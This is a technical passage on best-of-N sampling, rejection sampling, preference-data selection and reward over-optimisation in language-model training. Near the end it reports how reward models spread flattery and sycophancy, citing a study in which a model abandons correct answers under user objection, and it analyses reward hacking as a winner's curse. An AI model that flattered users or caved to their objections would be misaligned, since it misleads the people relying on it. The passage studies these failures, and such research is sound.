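The evidence that online training beats offline training is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why. Swamy and colleagues controlled for more than most comparisons do, and they cite academic, industrial and open-source studies that found the same advantage. Their own experiments cover one task and one family of fairly small models, so the gain of 10 to 12 points may not carry over to other tasks or models. Their online runs used the DPO loss throughout, so the gain came from having an explicit reward model label fresh responses, which a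 developer can do without PPO. Offline DPO remains a reasonable choice when sampling takes too much compute, when the fixed pairs resemble the policy's own responses, or when writing a good response is about as easy as recognising one.

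## Choosing the best of several responses when a model is used

A reward model can also improve a system's output without any further training of the policy. The usual method is best-of-N sampling, which has three steps:

1. The policy writes N responses to the user's prompt, each sampled independently.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The system returns the response with the highest score and discards the others.

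Choosing the best of N responses doesn't change the policy's parameters, so it works even with a model that a developer can reach only through an online interface. It uses only the order of the scores for a single prompt, so the arbitrary zero point and scale of a Bradley–Terry score don't affect the choice. The method only helps if the responses differ, and a policy that always chose its most probable token would produce the same response N times.

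### How much of the gain a fallible ranker keeps

Suppose 30% of a policy's responses to a problem are correct. The chance that four samples include at least one correct response is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 = 0.76$$

A perfect ranker would therefore raise accuracy from 30% to 76%. If the reward model instead scores a correct response above an incorrect one only 75% of the time, a correct response has three times the strength of an incorrect one in the Bradley–Terry model. When one of the four samples is correct, the Plackett–Luce model gives it a 3 in 6 chance of ranking first. Averaging over the possible numbers of correct samples gives an accuracy of 48%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 46.

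| How often the ranker puts a correct response above an incorrect one | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Very large N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 30% | 48% | 54% | 56% |
| 90% | 30% | 63% | 77% | 79% |
| 100% | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | 100% |

With an imperfect ranker, most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. The table's figures are also optimistic because they are based on random ranking errors. Real reward models have systematic errors, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of the responses will score highly because of such an error, so accuracy can eventually fall.

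In practice the loss can be much larger. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark. A single response was correct 22% of the time. With 32 samples, at least one was correct for 60.0% of problems, but a learned ranker chose a correct one for only 26.8%, so using the ranker achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement over a single response.

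### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

Best-of-N turns the original policy into a new one that favours high-scoring responses. The standard expression for its KL divergence from the original is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 nats for N = 16. To derive it, give each response a percentile $u$, the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. The percentile of one random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N percentiles has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N's choices is the expression above.

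The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, which requires that no two responses tie and that each has a negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is otherwise an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in N attempts, as with most long responses, but it can be far off for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" In their simplest example, a policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The true divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats for any N, but the formula grows without limit as N increases.

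Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability of returning each response, which is the chance that all N samples score no higher than that response, minus the chance that they all score lower. In the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 returns the three responses with probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. The average score is 1.53 and the KL divergence is 0.56 nats. The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective reaches 1.55 at the same divergence, so best-of-4 comes close to the best possible trade-off between score and divergence in this example.

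### The cost of sampling against the cost of training

Best-of-N adds no computation until someone uses the model, but then it multiplies the computation needed for every response. Faria and Smith (2025) estimate in *Sample, Don't Search* that the DPO training of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model took about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. A model of that size needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so generating a 500-token response takes about $8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes about the same number. Best-of-16 therefore adds about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per prompt, which exceeds the DPO training total after about 70,000 prompts. A popular chatbot would pass that point almost immediately, but a team with a few thousand hard problems may never reach it.

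The responses can be generated in parallel, so users don't have to wait N times as long. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) still counts delay as one of the method's two bottlenecks, along with choosing the right response. Speculative rejection saves computation by abandoning unpromising responses before they are finished, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also train a policy to imitate best-of-N's output with a single sample. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) says they do this because sampling N responses takes N times the computation.

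### Mathematics and web research in 2021

Two OpenAI projects supported the use of best-of-N. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a second model to predict which ones had reached the correct answer. At test time, this outcome reward model ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the top one.

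The system, with 6 billion parameters in each model, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution. Cobbe and colleagues describe the improvement as equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating 100 samples from the small model takes over three times as much computation as generating one from the large model, even before scoring. Ranking also didn't help when the training set was small. A large policy with a small ranker did much better than a small policy with a large ranker, which suggests that the ranker often relied on fairly crude signs of a bad solution.

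*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to open-ended questions, training GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write a response with references. The team first trained it to imitate people using the same browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. People preferred the reward model's pick of 64 responses from the 175-billion-parameter imitation policy to a single response from that policy 68% of the time. When the team instead used the reward model for reinforcement learning, people preferred the result to the imitation policy only 58% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 helped little.

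Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 worked better than reinforcement learning. Each of the 64 attempts could visit different websites, and the reward model could score the results afterward. The reward model had also trained mainly on responses from the imitation policy and from best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the output of reinforcement learning. The best-of-64 system's responses beat those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

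The 68% figure also shows how much a reward model can overrate the responses it selects. Beirami and colleagues prove that, by the reward model's scores, best-of-N beats a single sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, and that it comes close to this limit when responses rarely repeat. For N = 64 the limit is 98%, which is 30 percentage points above the rate at which people actually preferred the best-of-N response.

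### Combining scores with votes

When responses end in a short result, such as a number, the system can ignore the reward model and take the most common result. Score-weighted voting combines the two signals by adding up the scores behind each result. Suppose six solutions get these estimated probabilities of being correct:

| Final result | Scores of the solutions that reached it | Votes | Total score |
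| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 18 and weighted voting returns 15. A single solution that the reward model overrates can decide best-of-N, but it has less influence on a weighted vote. Bradley–Terry scores must be converted to positive weights before voting, because they can be negative and have no fixed zero. The usual weight for a score $r$ is $e^{r/\beta}$. Adding a constant to every score then multiplies every answer's total by the same factor, so the winner stays the same.

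Cobbe and colleagues combined ranking and voting more simply, by taking an ordinary vote among the top-ranked solutions. Counting the top three to five solutions worked best with 100 samples, and counting about the top 30 worked best with 3,200.

*MedPRMBench* (2026) compares all three methods on medical exam questions, using 64 solutions from each of three 8-billion-parameter policies. A step grader ranked the solutions, giving each one the score of its lowest-scoring step. Weighting the votes gave a small improvement that depended on the policy, but the grader wasn't reliable enough to choose a single solution on its own.

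### Using scores before the response is finished

Best-of-N generates every solution in full, even one that goes wrong in its first line. Beam search avoids this by using a process reward model to score solutions while the policy is still writing them. Suppose the system keeps four partial solutions and the policy writes four possible next steps for each. The process reward model scores the 16 extended solutions, the system keeps the best four, and the cycle repeats until they are complete. Monte Carlo tree search treats partial solutions as points on a tree. It divides its search between the branches with the best scores so far and those it has hardly tried, so an early low score doesn't necessarily end a branch.

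In beam search, one bad score can discard the only line of reasoning that would have worked. Search requires an estimate of how often the policy succeeds from a given step, so labels from repeated attempts may work better for search than for finding mistakes.

The same idea applies to agents, which take a series of actions such as editing files or visiting web pages. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies choosing among several possible actions at each turn. This is useful because actions change the environment, so a system can't always carry out several complete attempts and keep the best.

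Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model at every token. The system takes the likely next tokens, gives a score r to the text with each one added, and multiplies each token's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before sampling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 0 and 1, then with β = 1 their probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. A 500-token response with 20 candidates per token needs 10,000 scores, although the reward model can reuse much of its work from one token to the next. The reward model must also be able to judge unfinished text, which most training on complete responses doesn't teach.

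### Sampling from the best policy directly

The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Reinforcement learning trains a network to approximate this policy for all prompts at once, while sampling methods can approximate it for one prompt at a time. One such method, soft best-of-N, draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof that the KL error of soft best-of-N shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

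Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, builds a chain of responses instead. The system takes the current response $y$, picks a random position in it, and has the policy rewrite everything after that point to give a new response $y'$. It accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With β = 0.5, the system always accepts a version of the same length that scores higher, and accepts one that scores 0.5 points lower 37% of the time. If it rejects the new version, it keeps the current one and tries again. The unknown total $Z$ cancels because only ratios matter, and the system never needs the policy's token probabilities. Over many steps, the chain visits each response as often as the optimal policy would write it. The system then takes a vote over the chain.

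More computation therefore brings QAlign closer to a fixed target. In best-of-N, a larger N acts like a smaller β, so the target moves towards whatever response the reward model scores highest. Faria and Smith compared the methods on Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model before its preference training, using 1,024 samples per prompt and a general reward model.

| Method | MATH500 (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | IFEval (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
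| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Score-weighted vote | 53.0 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 51.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote after DPO training | 55.8 | 45.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign made the best use of the reward model, but 1,024 samples is an unfavourable setting for best-of-N, whose performance had already started to fall by that point. Weighted voting beat majority voting on three of the five benchmarks, and its low average comes mostly from IFEval, which tests whether open-ended text follows instructions. Such text has no final answer to count, so a "vote" means picking the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. The DPO-trained policy was slightly better than QAlign on three benchmarks, and QAlign's higher average depends mainly on TruthfulQA. A practical drawback of QAlign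 is that the steps in each chain must run one after another.

### Training a policy to be sampled many times

Ordinary training tries to make a single response as good as possible, which can leave N samples too similar to be worth ranking. Chow and colleagues instead train the policy on the result of best-of-N. When a program can check the reward, one version of their method trains only on correct responses and gives each a weight that depends on $p$, the policy's failure rate on that prompt:

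$$\frac{N p^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N}$$

With N = 32, the weight is almost zero for a problem the policy solves half the time, 0.13 for one it solves 10% of the time, and 0.85 for one it solves 1% of the time. Thirty-two attempts will almost certainly solve the first problem, so training concentrates on problems where another approach could determine whether any attempt succeeds.

On MATH, a related version that uses the checked reward raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 responses from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. Training with the checked reward also helped a learned ranker choose better responses, but including that ranker in training worked much better, raising best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Single-response accuracy also rose by 4 points, from 22% to 26%, so the policy improved but ranking added no more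 than before.

### Spending more computation on the judge

The other way to use extra computation is to judge the same responses more carefully. A scalar reward model gains nothing from scoring a response again, because it returns the same number every time, but a generative judge can write a different assessment on each run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge at DeepSeek to take advantage of this. For each prompt, it writes its own principles for judging the responses, criticises each response by those principles, and rates each from 1 to 10. They trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when its ratings picked out the right response and −1 otherwise.

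The system uses more computation by running the judge several times, with the responses in a different order each time, and adding up the ratings. With 32 runs, the total can range from 32 to 320, so it can separate responses that a single rating would leave tied. A second, scalar model predicts which of the judge's assessments are sound, and the system counts only the half that this model scores highest.

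| Runs of the 27-billion-parameter judge | Average on reward-model benchmarks, all runs counted | Average, best half counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

On RewardBench, adding up the results of 32 runs made this judge about as accurate as a 671-billion-parameter judge used once. However, the 3.1-point gain from voting alone is partly due to a low starting point. The judge needs some randomness to produce varied assessments, and that randomness lowers the quality of a single run. When the judge always chose its most probable token, one run scored 69.9. Compared with that score, 32 runs gained only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter.

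The judge was also weaker on pairs in which one response was verifiably correct, the kind of comparison that matters most for choosing among solutions. It scored 63.2 with 32 filtered runs, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same base model and compatible data scored 66.7 with a single pass. The judge's higher average came from other kinds of comparison.

Comparing responses with one another may be a better use of the computation. In *V1* (2026), a model compares pairs of its own solutions in a tournament, with more comparisons for pairs whose order is uncertain. On coding and mathematics benchmarks, this improved the accuracy of the chosen solution by up to 10% over scoring each solution separately.

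### What ranking adds to models that reason at length

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning check their work as they write. One long response may already contain several attempts and corrections, so an external ranker has fewer easy mistakes to catch.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) argues that a ranker has to beat majority voting to be worth using, and that reported gains often reflect the ranker's own skill at the task as well as its skill at choosing. A judge that can solve 80% of a set of problems will probably improve results when it chooses among responses from a policy that solves 60%, but the developer might do better to have the judge write the response.

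Some rankers do pass the first test. *CLUE* (2025) scores a solution by comparing the model's hidden states with those from earlier correct and incorrect solutions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a vote among the 16 highest-ranked of 64 solutions was right 70.0% of the time, versus 56.7% for a vote among all 64. That is a difference of only four of AIME's 30 problems. On GPQA, a larger set of science questions, the ranker raised another small model's accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%. *OPV* (2025) uses a verifier that checks a summary of the reasoning. It reports that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 55.2% to 73.3% as the computing budget grew. Part of that rise probably comes from having more samples, which would also help a vote.

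Ranking has a clearer role where voting is impossible and no program can check the result. Votes can't be counted for essays or large changes to a codebase, because no two are identical. These responses are also hard to score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a language model's scores for attempts at 36 computer tasks, with five attempts at each and a mixture of successes and failures. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and 14 of the 36 gaps were below 0.02. Scores this close can still put the attempts in the right order, but very little noise can reverse it. The paper proposes using a verifier that works as an agent and gathers evidence about what each attempt did.

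## Selecting training data with the score

Best-of-N multiplies the computation needed for every response users request. Rejection sampling moves that extra computation into training. The developer samples several responses to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the policy on the kept responses with the ordinary next-token loss. After training, the policy generates one response per prompt without the reward model.

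### What a policy learns from its own best responses

The policy generated all the text it trains on, so anything new it learns comes from the selection. In the earlier example with three possible responses, best-of-4 raised the best one's share from 20% to 59%. A policy that imitated those selections perfectly would produce the best response 59% of the time in a single attempt. A second round of best-of-4 would raise this to 97%, the same as best-of-16 from the original policy, because the best of four winners, each the best of four, is the best of 16. Real training falls short because the policy sees a limited set of prompts and imitates imperfectly.

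Reinforcement learning also trains on the low-scoring responses. In the earlier GRPO example, responses A, B and D had advantages of −1.07, −0.53 and +1.60, and C had zero. Rejection sampling would train on D and ignore the rest. Suppose A, B and D all contain the same invented citation. GRPO's updates to the citation's probability roughly cancel out because the three advantages sum to zero, but rejection sampling makes the citation more likely.

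*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, describes two further differences between rejection sampling and PPO. Rejection sampling generates several responses to each prompt, while Meta's PPO generated one. PPO also draws each batch from the most recently updated policy, whereas rejection sampling collects a whole dataset from one version of the policy. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds reduces the second difference.

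### Best response, threshold or pair

Developers can use scores to keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, drop every example below a threshold, or build preference pairs from high- and low-scoring responses. The table shows the result of applying each method to the same eight responses, whose scores are invented.

| Prompt | Scores of four responses | Best per prompt | Threshold of 2 | Preference pair |
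| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the capital of Australia | 3.1, 2.9, 2.8, 2.4 | Keeps 3.1 | Keeps all four | 3.1 over 2.4 |
| Prove a difficult inequality | 0.9, −0.2, −0.6, −1.5 | Keeps 0.9 | Keeps none | 0.9 over −1.5 |

The threshold removes the harder prompt. With a Bradley–Terry model, this could be an accident, because training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt. A score trained on ratings has a fixed zero point, but a threshold still favours easy prompts because models respond better to them. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) reports that one model's responses to simple machine-written prompts had higher average helpfulness scores than its responses to prompts from real users, which NVIDIA took as a sign that the real prompts were harder.

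Meta had this problem with code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter in which an earlier Llama 3 model could give each example one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only examples with both points. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. The team then revised responses to the hardest prompts until the responses passed. This filter used a language model's verdicts instead of a reward model's scores, but any fixed standard can have the same effect. Using a threshold is still better than not filtering, as the earlier experiment with pooled responses showed. Keeping the best response to each prompt avoids comparing responses across prompts, but it puts a bad response into the training data whenever all the responses to a prompt are bad.

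### Llama 2, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model with human feedback. It used only rejection sampling up to the fourth, then applied PPO after rejection sampling. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidate responses. Meta trained the smaller models on the responses selected from these candidates, which also transferred some of the large model's abilities to them.

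Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and the team trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far. The best available policy then typically generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the response that the reward model scored highest became fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the team trained the model with DPO, mainly on the most recent comparisons.

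Meta also filtered the fine-tuning data as a whole. It counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model gave it full marks. The two measures often disagreed, and accepting examples that passed either one gave the best recall on an internal test. Recall is the share of good examples that a filter keeps, so it doesn't reflect how many bad examples also get through. Accepting examples that pass either measure lets in the bad examples that each one wrongly passes.

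The smaller Llama 3 models improved substantially when trained on a larger model's coding data, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own coding data did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then added information that the model's own text lacked by running the generated code through parsers and unit tests and showing the model the errors. It kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and became correct after this feedback.

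NVIDIA relied much more heavily on a learned score for Nemotron-4 340B. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for fine-tuning and half for training the reward model. NVIDIA's pipeline generated over 98% of the data used for fine-tuning and preference training. The reward model scored three-turn dialogues, and NVIDIA dropped those that scored below a threshold. To build preference pairs, NVIDIA had several models respond to each prompt. When the responses could be checked against a known answer or by a program, NVIDIA paired a correct response as the chosen one with an incorrect response as the rejected one.

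For other prompts, NVIDIA first used a language model as the judge. The model compared each pair of responses twice, with their order swapped, and NVIDIA kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. NVIDIA later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, compared with 54% for the judge.

The first preference stage used DPO on 160,000 pairs whose chosen responses had passed a strict quality filter. DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart even when the rejected one is nearly as good, so the policy can unlearn good text. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), trains the gap between the implicit rewards to match the gap between the reward model's scores:

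$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\hat{r}(x,y_c)-\hat{r}(x,y_r)\;\big\|\;r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ converts each gap into a preference probability with the logistic function and measures the KL divergence between the two predictions. If the reward model scores the chosen response 0.4 points higher, the target probability is 0.60, and the gradient falls to zero once the policy reaches it. With DPO, the gradient at that point would still have a weight of $0.40\beta$.

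The DPO stage raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the policy followed every instruction by only 0.3 points, to 61.7%. Three rounds of RPO on 300,000 less strictly filtered pairs then raised it to 79.9%. RPO had almost twice as many pairs and started from the DPO policy, so the new loss may not explain the whole difference.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Developers still use rejection sampling. Lambert describes a round of it between the two reinforcement learning stages of DeepSeek R1. The filter has changed the most, because developers now use checks for many tasks that once needed a learned score.

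*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. To build the fine-tuning data for the reasoning version, the developers had another model write up to 16 solutions to each coding prompt and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They also used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, and simple rules to remove incomplete or repetitive reasoning. The final set had about 2.3 million examples. Before reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed prompts that it solved in more than five of eight attempts, because it had little left to learn from them.

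Olmo 3's preference pairs for reasoning don't use a score either. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. The premise of this method, called delta learning, is that the difference between the responses matters more than the quality of either. *Olmo 3* reports that more supervised training on Qwen3 32B's responses made the policy worse, but DPO on pairs containing such responses improved it. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's accuracy from 66.2% to 70.7% on AIME 2025 and from 75.8% to 81.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but lowered it from 83.9% to 80.6% on IFEval. The method removes the need to judge each pair, but it mislabels a pair whenever the smaller model gives the better response.

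NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a check to sort prompts as well as responses. For three sets of software bugs, a model attempted each repair eight times, and the developers measured how similar each attempt was to the real fix. If at least four attempts had a similarity above 0.5, the problem went into the fine-tuning data. Harder problems, which a simple threshold would have discarded, went to reinforcement learning if at least one attempt had any similarity to the fix.

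Learned judgement remains useful where a check comes too late to guide the choice of each action. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) collects training data from coding agents. At each turn, the agent proposes several actions, a judge picks one using a rubric, and the system carries it out. The run enters the dataset only if the final code passes its check.

### Which preference pairs to keep

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, propose keeping the pairs that are hardest for a DPO-trained model. They subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that DPO's gradient gives these pairs more weight than pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

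They used an existing Llama 3 model to select pairs, then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO on those pairs. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The policy's win rate before DPO was 2.6%.

| Dataset (pairs) | Accuracy: all data | Random 10% | Smallest gaps | Win rate: all data | Random 10% | Smallest gaps |
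| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP (385,000) | 70.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The selected pairs beat a random 10% every time, usually by 1 to 4 points. They matched or beat the full data for training policies, but the full data gave better reward models on three of the four datasets. Most of the policy's improvement came from training on any 10% of the data, and on Skywork a random 10% did better than the full data.

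One weakness is that the method ranks gaps by numerical value, so it starts with pairs where the selecting model strongly favours the rejected response. Some of these pairs are hard, but others are probably mislabelled. Qi and colleagues assume in their argument that well-labelled data have no negative gaps.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested which pairs help by estimating each pair's influence on held-out preferences. A pair has high influence if a training step on it would reduce the loss on the held-out pairs. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by estimated influence and continued training two small models on each third.

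Training on low-influence pairs made the models worse on test data. Training on high-influence pairs helped at first, but then the test loss rose while the average gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing, which suggests that the models were overfitting to a minority of pairs. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The test set had just 300 pairs, but both models showed the same pattern.

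Exact influence took about 10 hours to compute for the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two estimates that took 5 minutes. One is the implicit reward gap. The other is how much training a copy of the model on the held-out data lowers its loss on a pair. Their method keeps pairs in the middle range of both estimates. To compare it with other filters, they trained policies with DPO on the same share of UltraFeedback and measured each policy's win rate on AlpacaEval against the model it started from.

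| Policy (share of data kept) | All data | Random | GPT-4 ratings | Reward model | Middle range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (64%) | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 8B (64%) | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B (64%) | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B (52%) | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia 410M (56%) | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

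For every policy, filtering with a reward model beat training on all the data, which is good evidence for the older practice. The new method did even better and selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a model family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model that trains on it, so a single filtered dataset can't be ideal for every model.

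Qi and colleagues keep pairs with very small or negative gaps, while Zhang and colleagues drop them. Neither group tested the other's method. They also used different models to select pairs, and Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already finished preference training. If the labels are noisy, dropping pairs at both extremes of the gap seems safer.

### Lost variety and inherited errors

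Each round of selection narrows the training data further. Meta trained the third version of the Llama 2 chat model only on selected responses from the second. The third version improved overall but got worse at writing rhymes. *Llama 2* reports, without giving figures, that adding the best responses from all earlier rounds fixed the problem. The paper describes the decline as forgetting, and a narrower range of examples in each round would make forgetting more likely.

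The Llama 3 team protected variety more directly. It grouped similar dialogues, ranked the dialogues in each group by quality times difficulty, and went through them in that order, keeping only those that differed enough from the ones already kept. A small subset can also leave out whole skills. In Qi and colleagues' Skywork experiment, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons was 83.5% with all the data and 61.4% with the tenth selected for difficulty. A random tenth gave 63.4%, so the loss came mainly from the smaller dataset, but choosing difficult pairs did not prevent it.

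A reward model's errors also affect the data it selects. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses open with flattery, and the reward model always scores these above the others. If the highest-scoring of ten samples is kept for each prompt, 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the kept responses will open with flattery. Models trained on these responses learn the habit, even if their developers never used that reward model.

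Errors can spread even when no single example looks wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that doesn't write out long reasoning. When a user objected to its correct answers to factual questions, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Later reinforcement learning didn't reduce the rate.

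About half of that model's preference pairs compare a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that rate to 0.6%, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the two models caused the change. Yet the pairs contained no clear examples of giving in to objections. Only 4% of the dataset had more than one turn, and when just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

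Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't help, and a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The experiments cover models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of question, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But developers reuse datasets. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different model trained on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, which contrast responses from the same two Qwen models. Blank and colleagues didn't test those pairs.

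They recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models that give in about equally often. In practice, a judge could choose among responses from a large pool of models. Olmo 3's other main set of pairs used GPT-4.1 to choose among responses from 23 models, and training on that set alone produced less than half the increase.

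## What happens when the score is optimised too far

A reward model's score can be treated as the response's true quality plus an error. These errors can average out over ordinary responses and still be large for the responses that an optimiser selects, because picking the highest score favours overrated responses as well as good ones.

| Response | True quality | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
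| A | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.9 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| E | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| F | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The errors sum to zero, so the reward model is right on average. Best-of-6 returns C, the response with the largest positive error. C's score is 1.27 points above average, but its quality is only 0.37 points above average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

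Errors of this kind make optimisation disappointing, but they don't make it harmful. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and error both have a variance of 1, half of a high score is error on average. The best of 16 responses has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, so quality still rises as the gap between score and quality widens.

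Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest scores. Suppose a reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly, and their quality follows a standard normal distribution. The model badly misjudges some feature of the remaining response, giving it a score of 9 although its quality is −1. The average error is just 0.01 points, and about one random pair in 500 contains a misjudged response.

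| N | Chance that best-of-N returns a misjudged response | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.13 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.88 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9.00 | −1.00 |

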